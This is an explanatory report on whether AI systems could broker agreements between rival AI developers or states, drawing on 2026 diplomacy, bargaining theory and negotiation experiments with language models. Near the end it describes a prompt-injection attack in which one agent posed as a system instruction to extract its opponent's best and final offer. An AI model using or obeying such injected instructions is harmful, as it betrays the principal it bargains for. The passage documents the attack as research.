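# Can AI systems broker agreements between rival AI developers or states, and would people accept them?

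## What an AI broker would do, and what rivals have agreed without one

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. The companies compete with one another, as do their governments, and each side worries that pausing for safety would give the other the lead. These rivals might gain from agreeing to slow AI development together, share parts of it, or prohibit some uses, but for the most part they have not done so.

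Brokering an agreement between rival AI developers or states means finding terms that both sides prefer to having no agreement, settling the wording, and keeping the deal from collapsing once it is in force. If an AI does this work, the people it represents still have to approve the result. The AI could bargain well and still fail, because a deal that legislatures or boards reject won't take effect.

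Researchers can test whether today's language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can broker agreements and whether people would accept the results. For a future system that bargains better than any human diplomat, there are only arguments and published scenarios. Findings about current models may have little bearing on such a system, and these scenarios, however persuasive, aren't evidence about current models.

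### Four roles for an AI system

A principal is the person, company or state on whose behalf an agent acts, whether the agent is a lawyer, an ambassador or a piece of software. Here, a broker is any AI system that helps to produce or uphold an agreement between principals. This covers four different jobs. An adviser counsels a human negotiator, who does the bargaining. A delegate bargains for one side itself, within a mandate, which is the set of instructions that fix what it may offer and must refuse. A mediator serves both sides and proposes terms to them. An enforcer upholds the deal after it is made. The examples below are invented.

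| Role | Between two developers | Between two states |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A company's lawyers ask an AI which safety tests the rival would probably accept as a condition of release. | A foreign ministry has an AI search old treaties for wording that both governments have accepted before. |
| Delegate | Each company's AI trades offers on how long to hold back a new model, and neither may go beyond ninety days. | Each government's AI haggles over which accidents oblige a country to warn the other. |
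| Mediator | One AI hears both companies in confidence and proposes a common cap on the computing power of a training run. | One AI receives both governments' limits and proposes a number of inspections per year. |
| Enforcer | An AI with access to both companies' computing clusters halts any training run above the cap. | An AI that both states built together watches their data centres and reports breaches to both. |

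Each role in the table requires the principals to hand over more than the one above it. An adviser's bad suggestion does harm only if a human accepts it. A delegate can commit its side to a poor bargain, but only within its mandate. A mediator may have no power to bind anyone, yet it learns both sides' limits, which would be very valuable information to either rival. An enforcer has to act just when one of its principals would like it to stop.

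One system could hold two of these roles. The system that mediated an agreement might seem the natural choice to enforce it, because it would have information on why each clause is there. But this would ask a lot of two rivals, since the same system would hold both sides' secrets and have power over both.

### From mandate to implementation

Suppose two developers want to delay their next models by three months. Each company's leadership first gives its negotiators a mandate, which might let them offer the delay but not reveal how far training has got. The negotiators then bargain, and if they agree on a text, they fix its wording at signature. The text still needs ratification, the approval that makes it binding on the party the negotiators represent. For a company, that approval comes from those entitled to bind the firm. Who must approve is a legal question, and the answer differs between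 countries and between companies. During implementation, the last stage, both companies hold back their models and each tries to establish whether the other is really doing so.

Real agreements don't always follow these stages. Some bind on signature, and others are never ratified because nobody meant them to be binding. But the stages show where each kind of broker would work. Advisers can help from the mandate onwards, delegates and mediators during bargaining, and enforcers during implementation. No broker has an obvious role at ratification, because the principals themselves have to approve the agreement.

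A principal can also give most of its consent in advance, by granting a delegate a wide mandate and promising to accept whatever it negotiates. If a board lets an AI accept any terms up to a year's delay and treats the AI's signature as final, the directors have agreed to terms they have never seen. The approval that matters may therefore be the approval of the arrangement, before any agreement is drafted.

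### What the developers have promised one another

In 2026, AI developers have talked a lot about "pacing", which means deliberately limiting how fast the frontier (the most capable models of the day) advances. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" came out in July, and on 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The other two measures require other companies or governments to agree, and they remain proposals.

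Other laboratory heads replied quickly. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that Amodei was right. Musk's post did not commit xAI to anything. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that the industry does not need a general slowdown and pointed to a delay Meta had chosen for itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

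Anthropic and OpenAI have made matching promises, and either company could drop its own without breaking a contract. Once the embedded evaluators are at work, they would provide some checking, since outsiders inside a company can see whether it treats its models as it claims to. An agreement on the pace of AI development would also need some way to share such findings with competitors, and it is unclear whether the evaluators could do that.

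Seventeen days after the essay, on 29 September, the same companies did sign an accord with the US president at the White House. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Donald Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

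The accord is the furthest the American developers have gone as a group, and it involves more checking than anything else from that month, because an auditor is at least from outside the company. But the reported terms cover how each company governs itself and not how fast it builds, which probably explains how Zuckerberg could sign beside Amodei. Some weeks before the US-China summit, Trump had also asked American AI companies not to slow down, so as to stay ahead of China, according to *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* (Mint, 2026).

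Unease inside the companies has persisted. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay that warned against a "handover" of society to AI and urged researchers to leave the "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. By VOA's account, the essay offered no terms for companies to sign. Wang was not writing about brokers, but his essay is an early sign of how some people in the field might react to an AI with real authority over an agreement.

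### What the two governments have agreed

The official record between the United States and China starts in November 2023, when the two presidents agreed in San Francisco to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to Fudan University, the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024 and dealt with AI risks and global governance. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that more than two years had passed without official talks. She found the gap remarkable given the pace of AI development and the growing number of incidents with frontier systems.

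Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Both governments were worried about misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. That is a sensible place for rivals to begin, since neither loses by keeping weapons from such groups. By July officials were planning talks for September, before Xi's visit to the United States. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first AI dialogue under Trump. The Korea Times's *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September for talks on trade and AI, which Bessent called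 successful.

The two governments published separate lists of results on 25 and 26 September, at the end of Xi's state visit. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026), announced a bilateral communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, listed the same two items together in seventh place, but called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and placed the next exchange "in November".

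The two governments' accounts differed even on what to call AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", the term that Trump prefers. A Chinese spokesperson said only that China "respects the phrase used by the US side", as Global Times reported in *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. The choice of term matters little, but two delegations could also leave a meeting with different accounts of how they had defined a training run. This is a modest argument for a broker whose main job is to keep a single text in front of both sides.

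Neither list binds either government to do anything about AI except talk, and neither provides for any verification. The incident channel is the most concrete item, but the leaders agreed that it would exist and left nearly all the bargaining about it for later. The Greek technology publication InfoCom (2026) pointed out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* that the channel has no starting date, and that nobody has specified which incidents would justify its use or what information each side would pass on.

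Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position, according to the Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi said that AI must always stay under human control, which differs slightly from Trump's position but doesn't call for a slowdown. Around the time of the meeting, Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

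Through the autumn, Chinese officials asked for something wider than a bilateral forum. On 28 September the foreign ministry's spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the dialogue and called for the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, as Yeni Şafak reported in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposed that the two countries discuss rules and standards that would apply globally, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump rejects that approach, and VOA quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The two sides disagree about who should write the rules as well as what they should contain, and an AI that is good at finding a compromise between two numbers would not obviously help with that.

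Bessent has been more specific than anyone about what the dialogue is for. In September he named protocols for critical threats, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he added an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. He also told his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

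Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers by Chinese companies, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. So the official leading the American side of the AI talks was also tightening the limits on China's computing power in the week of the summit. That could be bad faith or ordinary bargaining from strength. Either way, any broker between these two governments would be working while both kept competing in earnest.

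Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must remain under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

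If it holds, this is the most substantial thing the two states have agreed about AI in 2026, because it rules out a use. But VOA noted that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Bessent also described it in two ways in one interview. In one version, humans take part in "any military decisions" that an AI makes, and in the other, a human has to be involved before a "major military operation" begins. The first version would cover every drone that picks its own target, while the second might cover almost nothing that happens after a war has started. The choice of version would affect the US military immediately, because Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, as Frudd (2026) recalled in *Bessent*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, warned in VOA's report that commanders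 under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions stay with people. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The public record up to early December does not show whether the exchange due by November took place. The Korea Times had taken the date to refer to the Shenzhen meeting, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue, but press accounts of that meeting describe no separate session on AI. The two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, or the exchange may have been delayed. The record contains no announcement that the dialogue has broken down and no later agreement on AI.

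Trade is a useful comparison because the same two governments were negotiating over it in the same months. The Board of Trade, which the leaders chartered in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and a working group on agriculture is to follow, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Board is also linked to tariff reductions on $30 billion worth of goods. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the newspaper that both sides may prefer to start with something easy and build trust from there. Negotiators can count soybeans and both customs services can inspect them, but the two governments have yet to settle what they would count for AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

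No AI system advises, bargains, mediates or enforces in any of these accounts, whether of companies or states, and all the negotiators named in them are people. This is only weak evidence that no AI system was used as an adviser, because staff on either side may well have used a language model to draft a paragraph or summarise a file, and journalists might not have heard of it. The evidence is stronger for mediators and enforcers, because both governments or both companies would have to know about such a system and agree to it beforehand, and none of them has mentioned one.

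## Why rivals in a race miss agreements that both would prefer

Research on war gives a reason to think that rivals in an AI race could both gain from agreeing, despite the thin record of 2026. A war costs both sides something, so both would have done better to accept its eventual settlement at the start. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational leaders from doing so. His answer applies to an AI race with few changes, because racing also costs both sides something.

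### The bargaining range

Suppose two companies or states, A and B, are racing to build a very powerful AI system. The prize is worth 100, A has a 0.6 chance of winning it, and each side loses 15 by racing. That loss covers the money wasted on haste, the safety tests skipped and the risk of an accident. These figures are invented.

If they race, A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. A should accept any division that gives it more than 45. B should accept any division that leaves it more than 25, so A's share must be less than 75. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between 45 and 75 to racing, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. Its width, 30, is the sum of the two sides' costs. In Fearon's notation, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>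 are the two sides' costs as fractions of the prize.

Fearon's argument rests on three assumptions: there is a true probability, p, that a given side wins, even if neither side estimates it correctly; neither side likes gambling for its own sake; and the sides can divide the prize finely. The third looks doubtful in an AI race, since only one side can be first. Fearon thought that money and concessions on other issues could usually compensate when a prize is hard to divide. In an AI race, the sides might split revenue, computing power or access to the finished system.

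Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that there is a range of agreements both sides would prefer even if nobody can divide the prize. The two sides could hold a lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6. A's expected payoff would be 60 and B's 40, against 45 and 25 from racing. The difficulty is getting the loser to stop building after the draw. Powell compared this to arbitration, which is cheaper than a lawsuit but of little use if the loser can go to court anyway.

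### When each side keeps its progress secret

The range from 45 to 75 depends on both sides accepting that A's chance is 0.6. In practice, each side has private information, meaning things it knows about its own strength, plans or limits that the other does not. Suppose each has made a breakthrough that the other hasn't heard of. A believes its chance is 0.8 and demands at least 80 − 15 = 65. B believes A's chance is only 0.4, so B expects 60 − 15 = 45 from racing and concedes at most 55. A demands more than B will concede, so they race.

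No deal is acceptable to both sides because their estimates are 40 points apart and the costs of racing total only 30. They could still settle if they disagreed less. With estimates of 0.7 and 0.5, for example, A would demand at least 55 and B would concede up to 65.

Fearon explains why rivals often can't settle their differences by sharing what they know. A side that wants a better deal has a reason to exaggerate, so the other side discounts what it hears. Even a side that could prove its strength may lose its advantage by revealing it. In Fearon's example, the war between Russia and Japan in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how far their army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement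 about the quality of Japan's forces, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. An AI developer with an unpublished training method is in a similar position, because a rival that sees enough of the method to be convinced may also be able to copy it.

Secrecy can cause a race even when a deal is available that B knows A would accept. Suppose B makes a single final offer and thinks A is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. An offer of 65 satisfies either kind of A and leaves B with 35. An offer of 25 satisfies only a weak A, so B gets 75 if A is weak and a race worth 20 − 15 = 5 if A is strong, for an average of 40. B does better on average with the low offer, even though it leads to a race half the time. B is rationally taking the kind of risk that Powell regards as typical of bargaining under uncertainty.

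Rivals who shared their secrets might still disagree about their chances of winning. Strictly rational rivals with the same evidence should reach the same odds, but Fearon accepted that real analysts can disagree because the world is complicated. He also knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis took an opponent's firmness as a sign that the opponent was militarily stronger than they had thought. AI probably makes such disagreement worse, because there is no obvious way to turn a benchmark score into a chance of victory. Goldstein makes this point in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* about conflict between humans and AI systems, but it also applies to rival states.

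### When a promise will not hold

Suppose now that neither side hides anything and both agree on the odds. A has a 0.6 chance of winning today, but both expect it to have a 0.9 chance next year, perhaps because its new data centres will be running by then. A offers a deal in which B holds back and receives 40 of the prize when it arrives. B would be glad to have 40, but next year A could race and expect 90 − 15 = 75, more than the 60 it would keep under the deal. A would then gain by breaking its promise, and B can work this out today.

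Next year A could get 75 without any deal, so the most it can credibly leave B is 25. A might leave B much less, because by then B would expect −5 from racing and would have little choice. If B races at full speed now, while the odds are still 0.6 to 0.4, it can expect 25. So B may well prefer to race now, although both sides would have preferred the original deal if anything could have held A to it. This is a commitment problem, in which an agreement fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself not to.

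Nobody in this example is deceived or unusually greedy. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* makes the same point about war. The rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept it, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. Fearon added that the declining state may fight even if it doesn't fear an attack, to avoid the peace it would have to accept later.

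Powell found that, in general, bargaining fails in this way when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains of the prize after each side has received what it could get by fighting. In the example, what A can secure by racing rises from 45 to 75, a shift of 30. The surplus is 100 − 45 − 25, which is also 30. Because the two are equal, a deal could just survive if A left B every point it credibly could. If A's chance were going to rise to 0.95, A could credibly leave B only 20, and B would do better to race now.

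A may therefore gain by limiting its own growth. It has no incentive to break its promise to leave B 40 as long as it expects no more than 60 from racing, which is true until its chance of winning passes 0.75. Fearon noted that European states which gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, to avoid provoking a preventive war. A cap on the computing power of training runs might likewise limit shifts in power, so the pacing that the developers discuss could help with bargaining as well as safety.

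A could also pay B in advance, with money or chips. But some payments shift the odds in B's favor. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use the advantage to press for more. Chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) also make the side that receives them stronger in the next negotiation.

A pause can fail even if the odds of winning stay fixed, because each side may gain by cheating. Suppose that whichever side secretly breaks the pause first adds 20 percentage points to its chance of winning. A would win with probability 0.8 if it cheated first, so it needs at least 65 to stay honest. B would win with probability 0.6 if it did, so it needs at least 45 and can concede at most 55. These are the same incompatible demands as in the case of secrecy, although here neither side is mistaken.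 Fearon doubted that such advantages often eliminate the range of acceptable agreements and thought it more plausible that they narrow it. In an AI race, a lot depends on how long a breach could stay hidden.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected in *The Armed Peace* that the standard account doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection seems strong when applied to AI. If B's sprint only delays A by six months, B has lost 15 and faces the same rising rival again. The expected 25 from acting now assumes that the contest permanently decides the outcome, and B's leaders might be wrong to count on that.

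### How much safety the racers give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which nobody makes a deal. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

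If n teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, where s is the level of safety and e is the enmity between teams. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises with a larger μ because cutting corners matters less when skill decides the race.

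Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

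The percentages aren't forecasts, and the pattern has exceptions. For example, adding teams lowers the risk when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. Under those conditions only weak teams cut corners, and they rarely win a crowded race.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race becomes more dangerous when all capabilities are public. The leader then bases its level of safety on the size of its lead, and gives up nearly all safety precautions when a rival is close behind. In the bargaining theory, by contrast, secrecy prevents agreement. The two results are compatible because the model assumes that no deal follows. Sharing information may be worth the risk if the talks succeed. If they fail, a mediator that has shown two developers they are nearly level could leave them in a more dangerous race than before.

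Emery, Park and Trager weaken this warning in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, luck plays a part, so a small lead doesn't guarantee victory. They found that public knowledge makes rivals compete less when they discover that they are far apart, and harder when they discover that they are close. The second effect is larger only in highly decisive races, where a slight lead nearly settles the outcome, and nobody knows how decisive the race for advanced AI is.

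In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants in an idealised game are very different from a government or a company board, but the result suggests that a side that thinks it is losing poses the greater risk.

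### Three responses to a rival about to deploy

Suppose B has convincing evidence that within two years A will be able to deploy a system that threatens B's interests. B can accept this, seek an agreement beforehand, or try to coerce A into stopping.

If B acquiesces, it avoids a conflict but lets A decide how much testing is enough and what the system is for. States have accepted a rival's new power before. For example, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while the Soviets acquired the atomic bomb and then the hydrogen bomb. In the worked example, if A's chance has risen to 0.9, B gets between 0 and 25 by acquiescing.

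An agreement before deployment could give B up to 55 on today's odds. It would have to specify the tests A's system must pass, and probably its permitted uses. Most governments would welcome medical research, but fundamental physics would be harder to agree on because it could lead to new weapons as well as new sources of energy. The agreement would also face the commitment problem, since B would need to know that A was keeping to the terms after deployment.

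Coercion includes sanctions, sabotage and the threat of military strikes. Iran's nuclear programme has faced all three. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, which delayed the programme but didn't end it. Sanctions helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States withdrew from it three years later. Coercion can support an agreement by making racing less attractive. If sanctions would reduce A's payoff from racing by 10, the least that A will accept falls from 45 to 35. But sanctions don't guarantee that either side will keep its word, and threats can escalate in ways that neither side intended.

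### Whether faster progress makes a deal harder

Powell's condition concerns how far power shifts in each period, so faster AI progress ought to make commitment problems worse. If A goes from 0.6 to 0.9 in three months instead of five years, the two sides have little time to adjust their terms step by step. Goldstein expects such jumps, partly because AI systems may help improve AI. He cites work by Fearon suggesting that rational rivals may still be able to bargain through a gradual shift in power.

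The worked example suggests that higher stakes help rivals settle only if leaders become more afraid of the race itself, and not just more eager to win it. This limits the common reply that faster progress raises the stakes and so adds to the pressure to settle. If the prize grows to 1,000 and each side still loses 15 by racing, the surplus stays at 30 while the shift in power grows to 300, and a deal becomes much harder to reach. If instead the prize stays at 100 but both sides fear a catastrophe and come to believe that they would each lose 40 by racing, the surplus is 80 and the shift is still 30. A would then keep its promise to leave B 40, because the remaining 60 is more than the 50 A would expect from racing, even with a 0.9 chance of winning.

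A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), supports this. In it, two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. They race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that supporters of racing have the payoffs wrong. Supporters see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that racing sacrifices safety, makes the opponent more likely to race too, and may bring smaller benefits than people suppose. If this is right, the range of agreements that both sides would prefer to racing is wider than most leaders think. But fear alone doesn't guarantee a deal, because a side that becomes frightened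 while it is falling behind might strike early instead of settling.

### What a broker could change

A broker could help by finding terms faster. In the example, a deal has to limit A's growth before A's chance passes 0.75. An AI system that could draft and compare thousands of versions of an inspection clause in a day might meet that deadline, while human diplomats who need eighteen months to agree on the wording might miss it. A mediator could also hear both sides' secrets and reveal only whether a range exists. An enforcer could make promises credible, and it might not need much power to do so. To hold A to its promise of 40, it would only have to impose a penalty slightly above 15 for a breach. These arguments come from a model and are not evidence about today's AI systems.

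Other obstacles would remain. Two rivals that reach an agreement would still face other competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. The leaders who decide may also suffer little of the harm. Fearon set aside wars in which leaders take the gains and citizens bear the losses. If the public would bear most of the harm from an AI accident, so that each side's leaders lose only 5 by racing, the range of agreements those leaders would prefer to racing shrinks to between 55 and 65.

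Agreement is hardest when leaders prefer winning to any division of the prize. Suppose sole victory is worth an extra 40 to each side's leaders, in glory or control, and that sharing the prize destroys this extra value. A now expects 0.6 × 140 − 15 = 69 from racing, while B expects 41 and so can concede at most 59, which means no division satisfies both. By Powell's argument, both sides would still do better with a binding lottery than with a race, but it is hard to imagine either government drawing lots for control of the world's most powerful technology. Some rivals may be even more hostile. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmity above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed.

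Powell's historical example is Britain in 1939. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, the British government became steadily more certain of what he wanted. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he did not "see any way of accommodating" Hitler, who was demanding land in the east. A mediator that fully knew both governments' aims could have told Halifax this sooner, but it would have had no terms to propose.

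## How well AI systems negotiate today

Even when there are terms that every rival would accept, a broker needs the skill to find them. Most of the evidence on today's language models is about delegates, which bargain for one side, rather than mediators. Researchers have had these models haggle over furniture, run the trade policy of invented countries, play a board game about alliances and act as leaders in a nuclear crisis. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already let AI agents handle real supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

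A delegate could be good at reaching deals but still fail its principal in other ways. It might agree to terms that leave both sides worse off than other available terms would, exceed its mandate or reveal it to the other side, or break its word once the talks are over. None of the main experiments measures all of these, so the evidence comes from different tests of different models.

### Reaching a deal

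The largest experiment is an online competition that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held in February 2025 (the date is from Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*). *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports that 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts, which are instructions in ordinary language, for AI agents. They practised on the sale of a used lamp and got feedback from a trial round on the price of a table. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each of several cases: the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Over the whole competition, 451 agents held 180,098 negotiations.

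The researchers then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and attention to the other side's needs) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own). Warm agents reached deals significantly more often. Dominant agents got more value in the price negotiations, but they had longer conversations, and long conversations tended to end without a deal. In the rental and job negotiations that produced a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. So warmth seems to have helped by keeping the other side negotiating.

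One participant told an agent called "The Art of the Deal" to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport first and then use what it had learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. MIT Sloan reports that it did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value.

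These findings are correlations, since participants chose their own prompts. People who told their agent to be warm may also have written better instructions in other ways. Each negotiation was also a single encounter between agents with no past or future dealings.

A high deal rate isn't always good, either. In the earlier example, two rivals each secretly overrate their chances, so no division satisfies both. Two faithful delegates should therefore fail to agree, and a delegate that closes the deal anyway has served its side badly.

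### Getting value from the deal

A deal is efficient if no other terms would make one side better off without hurting the other. When two sides bargain only over a price, whatever one gains the other loses. When they bargain over several issues, they can trade concessions. Suppose one AI developer cares most about how long a pause lasts and the other about what inspectors may see. Each can give way on the issue it cares less about, and both do better than if they had met halfway on each issue.

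Preparation appears to help agents find such trades. The overall winner of the MIT competition, "NegoMate", used chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, it set out its goals, ranked the issues and fixed the point at which it would walk away. Vaccaro and colleagues found that an agent built on this plan earned the most points in the multi-issue cases and ranked in the 99th percentile for the combined value both sides gained. Among negotiations that reached a deal, warmth had no significant effect on joint value. One successful agent is weak evidence about method, but for decades negotiation teachers have also advised people to prepare.

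The competition awarded points based on the written terms of each deal. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) tested whether deals are worth anything once signed. It simulates six invented countries that trade for five years and negotiate once a year over tariffs and shares of each other's markets. Software converts each signed deal into policy and calculates every quarter how many goods actually move.

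A valid deal can deliver less than the parties expected. If an exporter can ship 100 tonnes but has signed deals for 80 and 60, and both customers have equal priority, the simulation delivers about 57 and 43. Deals also affect outsiders, because a country that grants one supplier a larger share of its market leaves less for the others.

Kong and colleagues scored each country with an Economic Health Index, which combines growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and progress towards supply targets. They ran 100 games between five kinds of agent. The three that used a language model all used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

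| Agent | Proposals accepted | Economic Health Index (×100) | Trade targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 | 9.2% |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 | 28.4% |
| Language model told to reason step by step | 75% | 57.1 | 43.6% |
| The same, with a memory of earlier talks | 80% | 60.2 | 54.8% |
| TACTIC, which also plans, profiles its opponents and reviews past results | 85% | 68.8 | 71.3% |

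Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to a deal's value. This slightly overstates the case, since the five agents rank in the same order on both measures, but the gaps between them are very different. Moving from fixed rules to a language model raises the agreement rate by 40 points and the index by about 10, while moving from the memory agent to TACTIC raises the agreement rate by only 5 points and the index by almost 9. Judged by agreement rate alone, the memory agent and TACTIC would look nearly equal.

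Some agreements in TradeWar never took effect because the agents settled on broad language about market access that the software could not apply. Other deals passed every check but achieved little, because the exporter had no spare capacity or the deal covered the wrong goods. Kong and colleagues built both the test and the agent that won it, and they acknowledge that they may have fitted one to the other. They also chose the weights in the index, and different weights might change the ranking.

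### Keeping to a mandate

A delegate has to know something about its principal's limits, and the other side can try to extract them. "Inject+Voss", one of the best agents at claiming value in the MIT competition, did this through prompt injection, an attack that disguises an opponent's text as a command the model should obey. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction, telling the other agent to list three offers, from its opening position to its best and final one, and saying that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. Inject+Voss then rejected anything worse than what its opponent had revealed it would accept.

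In the earlier race between A and B, both sides preferred any division that gave A between 45 and 75 to no agreement. An even split of the surplus would give A 60 and B 40. If B's delegate reveals that it would concede up to 75, A's delegate can hold out for 74 and leave B with 26. The deal is within the bargaining range, and B's delegate has obeyed every limit on what it may accept, but B has lost almost everything it stood to gain from an agreement.

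The trick left a bad impression. When Vaccaro and colleagues asked the agents how they felt about each negotiation, Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12%. That hardly matters to the winner in a single sale of a chair, but a government that found out its delegate had lost this way would probably cancel the talks.

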